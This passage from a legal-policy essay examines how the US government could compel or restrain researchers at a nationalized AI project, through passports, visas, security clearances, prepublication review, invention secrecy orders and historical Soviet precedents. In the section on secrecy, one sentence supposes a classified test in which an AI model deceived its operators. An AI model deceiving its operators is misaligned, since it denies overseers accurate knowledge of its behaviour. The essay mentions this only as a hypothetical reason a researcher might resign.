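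- **Aptheker v. Secretary of State (1964).** Congress had made it a crime for members of Communist organizations to apply for or use a passport. The Court struck the law down because it applied to every member, whatever the person knew of the group's aims and whatever the reason for the trip.
- **Zemel v. Rusk (1965).** Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to satisfy his curiosity. The Court let the department refuse, because the restriction covered travel to Cuba by nearly everyone and did not depend on the traveler's politics.
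- **Haig v. Agee (1981).** Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had begun a campaign to expose the agency's officers and sources. The Court upheld the revocation of his passport, 7 to 2, finding that Congress had accepted the department's long-standing claim to such a power.

*Agee* is the most useful of these cases to a government that wants to stop a researcher from leaving. The State Department's regulations let it refuse or revoke a passport if a person's activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy. That might cover a plan to rebuild a secret American model in Beijing, though it probably should not cover a plan to improve a commercial chatbot there. Judges would still give considerable weight to the department's prediction of damage. The department would have to infer a researcher's intentions from her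 job offer, whereas Agee had announced his.

*Aptheker* would still help her against a broad ban, such as a statute denying passports to everyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory, because it would prevent holidays in Italy as well as jobs in China. The department also could not simply close China to American travelers, as it had closed Cuba. Since 1978, a statute has allowed such restrictions only for countries that are at war with the United States, have armed hostilities in progress or pose an imminent danger to travelers' health or safety. Another statute forbids the department to revoke a passport because of speech or beliefs that the First Amendment would protect in the United States.

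The government can revoke a passport before holding a hearing. In *Agee*, the Court held that a statement of reasons and a prompt hearing after the revocation were enough, because advance warning might have given Agee time to do the harm the revocation was meant to prevent. Under current regulations, the State Department must explain a refusal or revocation in writing, and the person generally has 60 days to request a hearing. A researcher due to start a job abroad within a week could lose it even if she eventually won.

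A clause in a September 2025 House bill would have given the secretary of state broader power to revoke passports, covering anyone he judged to have knowingly aided terrorist groups, even without a conviction. The bill's sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, dropped the clause after critics warned that officials could use it to punish speech.

Revoking a passport is of little use once a researcher has left the country. The State Department revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he disclosed secret surveillance programs. US officials said he was still in Hong Kong at the time, but he flew to Moscow the next day. The loss of his passport helped strand him there, and he has lived in Russia since.

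### Visas push people out

The government can most easily put pressure on foreign researchers through their visas. Reliable counts of AI researchers by nationality are hard to find. The closest is a study by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, of leading authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and 25% elsewhere. The share on temporary visas must be well below the 63% with foreign first degrees, because many of those researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents. The figures also include universities, so they may not describe the frontier laboratories.

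The State Department has been revoking visas much faster. On August 10, 2026, it announced that it had revoked more than 175,000 since President Trump's return to office, most of them, it said, for "criminal activity" (Greene, 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*). By October 20 the total had passed 300,000 (EconoTimes, 2026, *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000*). That is about 125,000 in ten weeks, compared with about 75,000 in the seven months before August. The totals do not show how many of the visas belonged to researchers.

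Revoking a visa requires much less of the government than ordering someone to stay, because officials can do it at their discretion and without a prior hearing. The holder can no longer use the visa to return from a trip abroad, and she can face deportation if she is in the United States. Courts can review the revocation only in a deportation case where it is the sole ground for removal. Presidents have also used section 1185, the law behind the departure rules, to keep people out. President Carter cited it when he authorized the revocation of Iranians' visas during the hostage crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Authority to Exclude Aliens* (2017).

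This makes visas effective mainly against a researcher who wants to stay in the country. An official could hint that her renewal depends on joining the project, though under *Kozminski* an explicit threat of deportation could count as legal coercion. If she has an offer from Beijing, the same threat only gives her another reason to accept it. Carrying out the threat would also give China her knowledge, unless the government forbade her to leave. She would then be in Qian's position, deportable but confined, and would still not be working for the project.

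## Security clearances as leverage: from Oppenheimer to SentinelOne

Qian's troubles began when the Army revoked his security clearance. A researcher at a nationalized project would probably need a clearance too, and officials could threaten to withdraw it without Congress passing a conscription law. The best-known American to lose one was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

### Four weeks in 1954

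By 1953 Oppenheimer ran a research institute in Princeton and was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled nuclear research. That November a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then gave him the choice of resigning quietly or contesting the charges. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing because he thought resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

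Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives, whom the AEC had largely known about when it cleared him in 1947. The most damaging involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley. During the war, Chevalier had told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but waited months to report the approach, and then gave security officers a false account of it. The AEC also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and persuading other scientists not to work on it.

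A three-man board heard the case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Its members had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. On June 29, with one day left on his consulting contract, the commissioners agreed, 4 to 1. They relied on his character and associations and said they did not hold his opinions on the bomb against him.

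In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, deserved a clearance.

The AEC was trying to get rid of Oppenheimer, so his case does not show that a clearance can keep a scientist at work. But the board's complaint that he lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb would worry AI researchers with doubts about a military model. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested his treatment, though no mass resignation followed.

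### Why losing a clearance can end a career

A researcher can apply for a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors her. Investigators then look into things like her debts, drug use and foreign contacts. An official grants the clearance only if it is "clearly consistent" with national security, and even then she may see only the secrets her job requires. If she leaves her job on good terms, another employer can usually reactivate her clearance within about two years. If the government revokes it, she must disclose the revocation whenever she applies again.

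How much a researcher loses with her clearance depends on how much of her field is classified. Today, she can still build commercial models without one. If a nationalized project classified its training methods, a researcher who lost her clearance could no longer read her own code, and the project would have no work for her. If the government also classified those methods at every other American laboratory, no similar job in the country would be open to her. Nuclear weapons designers are already in roughly this position.

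Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, although agencies can give foreigners limited access when they need a rare skill. A classified project would therefore lose many foreign researchers at the outset, and it could not pressure them by threatening to revoke a clearance they never had.

### What judges will review

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying on informants whose statements he could not see. He lost a job that paid $18,000 a year and eventually found work as an architectural draftsman for $4,400. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized officials to take away a person's profession without letting him confront the witnesses. The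 Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if either had authorized it.

Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gives contractors' employees written reasons, a chance to reply and, in most cases, the right to question hostile witnesses. Later orders gave federal employees similar protections. Officials can omit some of these steps if they certify that following them would harm national security.

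The Court gave much less protection to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State who lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held, 5 to 3, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not reconsider the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that granting a clearance depends on predicting how someone will behave, and that outsiders cannot sensibly judge such a prediction. The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

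Less than four months later, the Court decided *Webster v. Doe*. The CIA had dismissed a technician after he told the agency that he was gay. A statute let the CIA's director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable, so the Court held that judges could not review his reasons in the ordinary way. But it allowed the technician to argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims. The case was about a dismissal, so lawyers still dispute how far it helps someone who has lost only a clearance.

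Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a nuclear physicist and US citizen born in Egypt, worked at a naval reactor laboratory near Pittsburgh and had publicly criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008 and, citing national security, refused him a hearing. He had moved to Egypt by the time the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on his case in 2010. The court agreed that it could hear constitutional claims about the process, but it rejected his retaliation claim because he could not prove it without asking judges to examine the department's reasons.

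The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, went further in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), a suit by an FBI agent. It held that judges may not review even a constitutional challenge to the substance of a clearance decision, at least unless Congress provides otherwise. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit also relied on *Egan* in ruling against a former Homeland Security employee, who said officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination.

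In 2014 Congress barred agencies from revoking a clearance because its holder lawfully reported wrongdoing, but the holder can appeal only within the executive branch. The law could protect a researcher who reported a dangerous model to an inspector general, but probably not one who complained to a newspaper.

### Chris Krebs and his employer

Chris Krebs ran the federal cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when President Trump fired him for rejecting claims that fraud had decided that month's election. Krebs later became an executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and told the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to investigate his time in government. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, naming SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether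 those clearances served the "national interest". A similar order that day against another former official covered people at the University of Pennsylvania.

Nobody accused SentinelOne's other employees of anything. The company said fewer than ten of them held clearances, and it promised to cooperate with the review. Krebs resigned a week after the order, saying the fight was his and not the company's.

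The order gave companies a reason not to employ Krebs, even though the government had no contract with him to cancel. A president could likewise suspend clearances at an AI laboratory that hired a researcher who had quit the nationalized project. SentinelOne could have operated without its few cleared staff, but a laboratory that depended on classified contracts might decide not to hire the researcher.

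The threat to suspend clearances would be less credible against the project's own contractor. If most of its researchers needed clearances, suspending every clearance would stop the work the government wanted done.

### The law firms and Mark Zaid

In spring 2025 Trump also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked. The orders suspended lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won before a different judge. In the Jenner case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) told agencies to stop the clearance reviews the order had started and to reverse any suspensions.

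Nine other firms made deals instead, promising $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). They faced several threats at once, so the deals do not show how much the clearances mattered. But they are a rare example of a president using such threats to obtain professional work.

Mark Zaid's case concerns only his security clearance. Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence staff, had held a clearance for more than two decades. One of his clients made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested that he should be sued for treason. On March 22, 2025, Trump told every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others on a list. The list also included Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris, according to the ACLU of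 D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

Zaid sued in May 2025, and Judge Amir Ali ruled for him on December 23 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The government argued that *Egan* barred courts from reviewing the case. Ali answered that Zaid was objecting to the government's failure to consider whether he could be trusted before revoking his clearance, not asking a judge to decide that question. The government admitted that nobody had considered it.

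To decide the retaliation claim, Ali asked whether Zaid had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and whether the speech had caused the response. The government hardly disputed the first two points. For the third, Ali relied on Trump's insults and on timing. A news report that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance had appeared four days after Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees. The government suggested that Trump might have wanted to protect secrets, but Trump's memorandum did not mention national security. Ali found that Zaid's legal work was the only reason for the revocation.

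For his due process claim, Zaid had to show not only that he had lost his clearance but also that the government had shut him out of his chosen career and damaged his reputation. He had turned away clients whose cases involved secrets, and he could no longer see a whistleblower complaint he had helped an existing client file. Officials had also publicly accused the people on the list of abusing public trust. Ali concluded that Zaid would probably win on this claim, the retaliation claim and the claim based on his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

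Ali also let Zaid pursue a claim that the memorandum was a bill of attainder. Courts have usually applied the ban on such bills only to legislatures, but Ali doubted that the framers of the Constitution meant to let presidents do what Congress could not.

The injunction protects only Zaid, and agencies may still revoke his clearance for other reasons through the ordinary process. In January 2026 the government said it would obey the injunction while it appealed, but Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the government left open the possibility of a new revocation. The appeals court in Washington heard his case and the law firms' on May 14, 2026. The court had still not ruled in June, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech group that supports Zaid, and it does not seem to have ruled since.

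A researcher could use Ali's reasoning if she criticized the project and a presidential order ended her clearance the next day. It would help her much less if a security officer opened an ordinary review, interviewed her about a relative in Shanghai and found her unreliable. Under *Lee*, a judge in Washington could not ask whether her criticism was the real reason, so the rulings mainly restrain officials who act hastily or state their motives openly.

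### The government's case for unreviewable discretion

In Zaid's appeal, the government argues that the Constitution puts the president in charge of the nation's secrets and gives judges no standard for deciding whom he should trust, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*. It adds that nobody is entitled to a clearance.

This argument is strong when an agency has actually assessed someone. A mistaken approval could give a rival the methods behind a frontier model, a greater harm than one person losing a job to a mistaken refusal. The evidence may come from an informant whom the government cannot name. A judge who restored the clearance would also force officials to share secrets with someone they distrust, and would bear none of the blame if that person betrayed them.

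These reasons do not justify an order that skips the assessment. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, by an expert witness for the other side, compares suspending clearances across a law firm to suspending those of all Jews or Muslims. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer accepted something close to that comparison when he told the judges that they could not review a revocation based on race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). One of the three judges, Neomi Rao, nevertheless questioned whether precedent left the court any room to decide the clearance issue.

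If the government wins, a president could remove any researcher from a classified project for any reason, and the researcher would have no remedy in court unless Congress created one. *Egan* and *Lee* both allow Congress to do that. For example, a statute setting up the project could let its staff appeal to a panel of judges with clearances.

### Whom the threat can hold

Revoking a researcher's clearance stops her from working, usually the same day, so the project can use the threat of revocation to get her labor only until it carries out the threat.

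The threat of losing a clearance is most effective against someone who loves the research and can do it nowhere else. She might work on a weapons model she dislikes, or decline to sign an open letter, to avoid a clearance review. Paul Clement, who argued for the law firms, said that under the orders lawyers could keep a clearance or sue the administration, but not both. The same choice could keep a laboratory quiet even if the government never revoked a clearance there.

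Someone who plans to teach, retire or build commercial products has much less to fear from losing a clearance. She will lose access to secrets when she resigns anyway, and a revocation would matter only if she later wanted to return. Nor would it make a job offer from Beijing less attractive. Her legal duty of secrecy could still restrain her, because it outlasts the clearance.

In an intermediate case, a researcher wants to leave the project for another classified laboratory, and the project's director warns her that she will lose her clearance if she does. This would work much like the wartime job freezes, since she could quit but could not practice her profession elsewhere. Under *Kozminski*, a court would probably consider this a painful choice, not legal coercion. She might have a stronger claim under the First Amendment if she was leaving in public protest, or under the Due Process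 Clause if officials also called her disloyal.

A threat to a researcher's clearance would become legal coercion if she could also go to prison for quitting. Clearance applicants fill out questionnaires about their past, and a deliberate lie is a federal crime. Suppose an official finds that a researcher concealed a foreign bank account and offers to keep the file from prosecutors as long as she stays at the project. The government may prosecute her for the lie, but if it uses the prosecution to keep her at work, she faces prison for quitting, much as the worker in *Bailey v. Alabama* did. She would have a strong Thirteenth Amendment defense if she could prove the bargain.

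A manager at a private contractor could also break the law by threatening to report a researcher as a security risk unless she stayed. The federal forced-labor statute defines abuse of legal process to include using an administrative procedure for a purpose it was not designed for. Clearance reviews exist to protect secrets, so using one to stop a resignation seems to fit that definition. The statute also lets victims sue, which matters because the Justice Department might not want to prosecute a company running the government's own project. She would have difficulty proving that the manager meant to threaten her, because a manager with an honest concern about her foreign job offer has a duty to report it and might mention that duty in the same conversation in which he asks her to stay.

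## Lifelong secrecy, prepublication review and invention secrecy orders

A researcher who leaves a classified project loses access to classified information but must keep the project's secrets for the rest of her life. Many intelligence staff also agree to prepublication review, which means sending their writing to the government for approval before publishing it. Other secrecy laws bind people who never signed a secrecy agreement. These rules all leave a researcher free to quit, so her main objections to them would rest on the First Amendment.

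### Frank Snepp's book

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he agreed not to publish "any information or material relating to the Agency" without its approval, during or after his employment. He made much the same promise when he left in 1976. The next year he published *Decent Interval*, a harsh account of the CIA's conduct as South Vietnam collapsed. He had led officials to believe he would submit the manuscript, but he never did.

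The government sued Snepp. It conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, and argued only that he had broken his promise to let the CIA review it first. The trial judge ordered him to submit his future writing for review and imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which required him to hand them over to the government. Snepp had received about $60,000 in advances by the time of the suit. An appeals court upheld the review order but let him keep the money, because he had a right to publish unclassified information.

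In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices restored the constructive trust without full briefing or oral argument. They reasoned that a former officer who relies on his own judgment may reveal information that only the CIA would recognize as important. The agency's director had testified that some foreign sources stopped working with it after Snepp's book and others like it. The majority answered the First Amendment claim in a footnote, calling the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest. They added there that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express agreement. The government could cite that remark against a researcher who joined a nationalized project before officials had drafted a secrecy agreement.

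Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the CIA would have had to clear the book exactly as it stood, so Snepp's profits did not come from his failure to submit it. Stevens compared Snepp's promise to a noncompete agreement, which courts enforce only if it is reasonable in length and scope. Snepp's promise had no time limit. The majority replied that the law on noncompetes had "no bearing" on a CIA contract.

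Stevens's comparison fits an AI researcher better than Snepp. A former spy can earn a living without writing about spying, but scientists get jobs largely based on their published work. Almost anything a former project researcher wrote about AI might relate to the project.

A constructive trust does not cap the amount the government can recover. The standard secrecy agreement for people with clearances now assigns to the government any payment they receive for disclosing classified information without permission. If a foreign laboratory paid a researcher $20 million for the project's methods, the government could claim all of it, though it might struggle to collect from someone living abroad.

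### Waiting for permission

The limits on review come mainly from *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). In that case the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a similar agreement against another former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti. The court held that the agency could block only classified information that was not already public. It expected the CIA to respond within 30 days and said that authors could ask a judge to review a refusal. Marchetti and his co-author then submitted their book, and the CIA demanded 339 cuts. After negotiations and another lawsuit, the publisher released it in 1974 with 168 blank spaces.

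Today an author normally sends the manuscript to the agency where she last had access to secrets. That agency may consult others, and each can ask for cuts. The author can suggest new wording, appeal within the agency and finally sue. The duty to submit work for review covers books, articles and lectures, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) also expect former staff to submit résumés.

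Review often takes far longer than 30 days. The Pentagon spent about eight months reviewing former Navy investigator Mark Fallon's book about torture and demanded more than 100 cuts. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his memoir at the end of 2019. By late April 2020 the official reviewing it had concluded that no classified information remained, but the White House started a second review and withheld its approval. Bolton published anyway. A judge refused to stop him because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies, and in 2021 the government dropped its claim to his profits.

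Fallon and four other former employees challenged the whole prepublication review system in 2019. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the suit with the American Civil Liberties Union, says in *Edgar v. Haines* that the rules cover millions of people. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, the plaintiffs complained that agencies did not tell authors clearly what to submit and gave reviewers too much discretion. The Media Institute (2021) supported a brief arguing that review also restrains publishers, who have not signed secrecy agreements.

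The Fourth Circuit rejected these arguments in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), finding the rules reasonable and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, so *Snepp* remains the law.

An eight-month delay is annoying for a memoirist, but it could make an AI paper worthless, because another team may publish the same result first. Suppose 500 former project researchers each submitted four papers a year and each paper took ten hours to check. Checking them would take 20,000 hours a year, the work of about ten full-time reviewers. The government could easily afford ten salaries, but the reviewers would have to know the project's methods well enough to recognize them in a paper, and a project can least spare the people who know them that well.

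### Patents under secrecy orders

A researcher who resigned from a private laboratory the week before the government took it over would have no secrecy agreement with the government. Trade secret law and her former employer's confidentiality agreement would still bind her. The government could also restrain her under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, but only if someone applied for a patent on her work.

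1. **Screening.** The patent office checks new applications for sensitive technology and shows the relevant ones to defense agencies. An inventor generally needs a license to seek a foreign patent during the first six months.
2. **The order.** If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2025). It then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention.
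3. **Renewal.** An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An order made during a war or national emergency can continue for the whole of it and some months beyond. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce.
4. **Penalties.** Anyone who knowingly breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years and pay a fine of up to $10,000. The inventor may also lose the right to a patent.
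5. **Compensation.** Once the patent office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the owner can ask the agency to pay for the harm the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum, the owner can sue.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. The government issued 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, mostly at the request of the armed services. The total rose to 6,543 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*.

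Most secrecy orders cover inventions in which the government has a stake, such as those it paid for. It also issued 25 "John Doe" orders against private inventors in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these John Doe orders were especially open to a First Amendment challenge but found no case of an inventor bringing one. In its 2018 report, it noted that the government had not released the criteria for imposing orders, which makes the scope of the system hard to judge.

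The Invention Secrecy Act would do little to contain frontier AI, because patenting an invention eventually means publishing it, and laboratories usually prefer to keep their training methods secret. A researcher can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Even if she received an order, it would cover the invention in her application, not her general skill.

### Information that is born secret

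The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear information even when private citizens work it out for themselves. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their special materials and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it. Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that this will harm the United States faces up to ten years in prison.

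The main test of this rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb is built from published sources, interviews and factory tours. A Wisconsin magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print his article. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought that allowing publication by mistake could lead to nuclear war, while blocking it by mistake would only curtail the magazine's freedom for a time.

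The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November. Warren's order had kept the article out of print for six months, but the order is a weak precedent because no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they arise.

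Congress could create a similar category for AI, covering, say, unpublished methods for training models above a certain size. The researcher who resigned before the takeover could not then share those methods with any laboratory that lacked authorization. Such a law would be harder to defend than the nuclear rule. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government controlled nearly all American work on nuclear weapons, whereas knowledge of AI training is spread across private companies, universities and foreign laboratories. Congress would also have to separate secret methods from the thousands of papers already published, and researchers might stop discussing ordinary ideas for fear of prosecution.

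### Two cipher makers in 1978

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a patent application for a device that encrypted data. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had requested the order. That spring it also obtained one against Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler with their own money.

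Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and newspapers and members of Congress took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a milder arrangement. In 1981 a committee of scholars recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, though Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented.

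The inventors won because the orders were specific and public. Each order named an invention and threatened a penalty, so Davida could show people what the government was doing to him. But publicity and politics, not a court, got the orders lifted, and the law the NSA used to obtain them has hardly changed.

### A request without an order in 2026

In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, had restricted access to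 the findings, and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause in the statement, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The next day Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026), that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see important findings first. Reuters's two anonymous sources said that Google had also paused such research, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three companies had complied (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal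 requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA may have asked the companies because it had no clear power to order them. As far as is known, the companies had not sought patents on the weaknesses, and mathematical facts cannot be patented anyway. The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. The results of a team that worked closely with the NSA might meet that definition. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it.

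That would be an extreme restraint, because they would lose the work without having left their jobs or broken a promise. But individual researchers have less to challenge than Davida had, because the government has sent them no order and a private employer may tell its staff to stop a project. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech, but a researcher would have to show that the NSA had threatened her employer and not merely asked.

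OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. But Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts argued that controls would harm national security. The NSA has a better case than it had in 1978. Davida and Nicolai had built ways to protect messages, whereas publishing a method of breaking widely used encryption could expose everyone who had not yet replaced it. That argument supports a delay of months while people switch to newer standards, but not a permanent ban.

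### Consent and prior restraint

Critics of these rules object most to prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein did when he challenged export licenses for encryption. The Supreme Court rejected such a restraint in 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Stevens warned in *Snepp* that an agency could use review to delay a critical book or pressure its author into changing more than secrecy requires. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that the government may protect real secrets but argues that the current system covers too much and suppresses political speech.

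The government replies that a leak cannot be undone and that one author rarely knows how a rival might combine her facts with others. It also argues that former officials agreed to review in return for access. This second argument is weaker against staff whose laboratory the government seized, as with the bans on foreign jobs, though *Snepp* suggests that judges would still enforce those employees' promises.

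The government cannot rely on consent against Morland, Nicolai or the researcher who resigned before the takeover, so it would have to show that publication would cause grave harm. It might succeed with a method for breaking bank encryption, but it should fail with a general paper on training models more cheaply.

### Leaving without the work

Secrecy can still discourage a researcher from quitting. If she spends four years on a project without publishing, she leaves with a gap in her record. She can tell a university that she led a team, but perhaps not what the team achieved, and she cannot reuse its code or secret methods. A famous researcher can get a job on her reputation, while a junior one may find it safer to stay. But secrecy could also hurt recruitment, since young researchers who foresee the gap may never join.

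Prepublication review protects tacit knowledge poorly. A reviewer can delete a paragraph from a paper but doesn't see the advice a researcher gives a new colleague. As in trade secret cases, the government would have trouble separating what she learned in secret work from her general skill.

Secrecy may work better at keeping her colleagues from following her. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 with the British team because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he asked to leave. By his own account, security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he disproved most of it. They let him go on condition that he not discuss his reasons with the other scientists. The official explanation was that he was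 worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

Rotblat returned to Liverpool, turned to medical physics and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Others might have stayed even if they had heard his reasons, since many still wanted to end the war with Japan. But because he kept silent, they did not have to consider those reasons while they were building the bomb. He did not publish a full account until 1985.

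A modern secrecy agreement covers classified facts, not opinions, so a researcher could announce that she had resigned because she thought the project was dangerous. If her reason was a classified test in which a model had deceived its operators, she could not describe the test to the public. While she still worked there, she could discuss it with cleared colleagues whose jobs required them to know, but after she left, they could not lawfully discuss it with her.

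## How other states have compelled or confined scientists

The Soviet Union ordered scientists to work and forbade them to leave, and wartime Britain gave itself the power to do both. The Manhattan Project let Joseph Rotblat leave as long as he kept quiet about his reasons, but a Soviet physicist who left his institute without permission the same year could have gone to prison. China now relies more on controlling whether AI specialists may leave the country.

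### Quitting as a crime

A Soviet decree of June 26, 1940 forbade workers and office staff to leave their jobs without the director's permission. The director had to release people who were medically unfit or had won a place at a college. Anyone who left without permission faced two to four months in prison. Courts convicted about two million people under the decree in the second half of 1940, roughly 320,000 of them for quitting and the rest for absence or lateness. A decree of December 1941 raised the penalty in war industries to between five and eight years.

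Another decree, in October 1940, let ministers transfer engineers, technicians and skilled workers between enterprises. The state could therefore send an engineer to a distant factory and jail him for leaving it. Even so, many workers fled the war plants, and courts convicted large numbers in their absence because the police could not find them. The government repealed the June decree only in 1956.

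The Soviet decree openly punished workers for quitting, whereas Alabama claimed to be punishing fraud when it prosecuted Alonzo Bailey. An American version of the decree would therefore fall squarely under the rule in *Bailey*.

### Prison laboratories

The Soviet state needed engineers who had trained before the 1917 revolution but did not trust them. Before the Shakhty trial of 1928, the secret police arrested 53 specialists and accused them of counterrevolution. The court sentenced 11 to death, and the state shot five, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia’s century of scientific autarky*. From 1930 to the 1950s, the state also ran secret laboratories, known in slang as sharashkas, staffed by prisoners whom officials picked from camps and prisons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sharashka*.

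Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes a simple scheme in which the Soviet state accused older specialists of sabotage, locked them up and made them work on weapons or industry. That description fits some early cases better than the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938, when the police shot many specialists and sent others to ordinary labor camps before anyone thought of using their skills.

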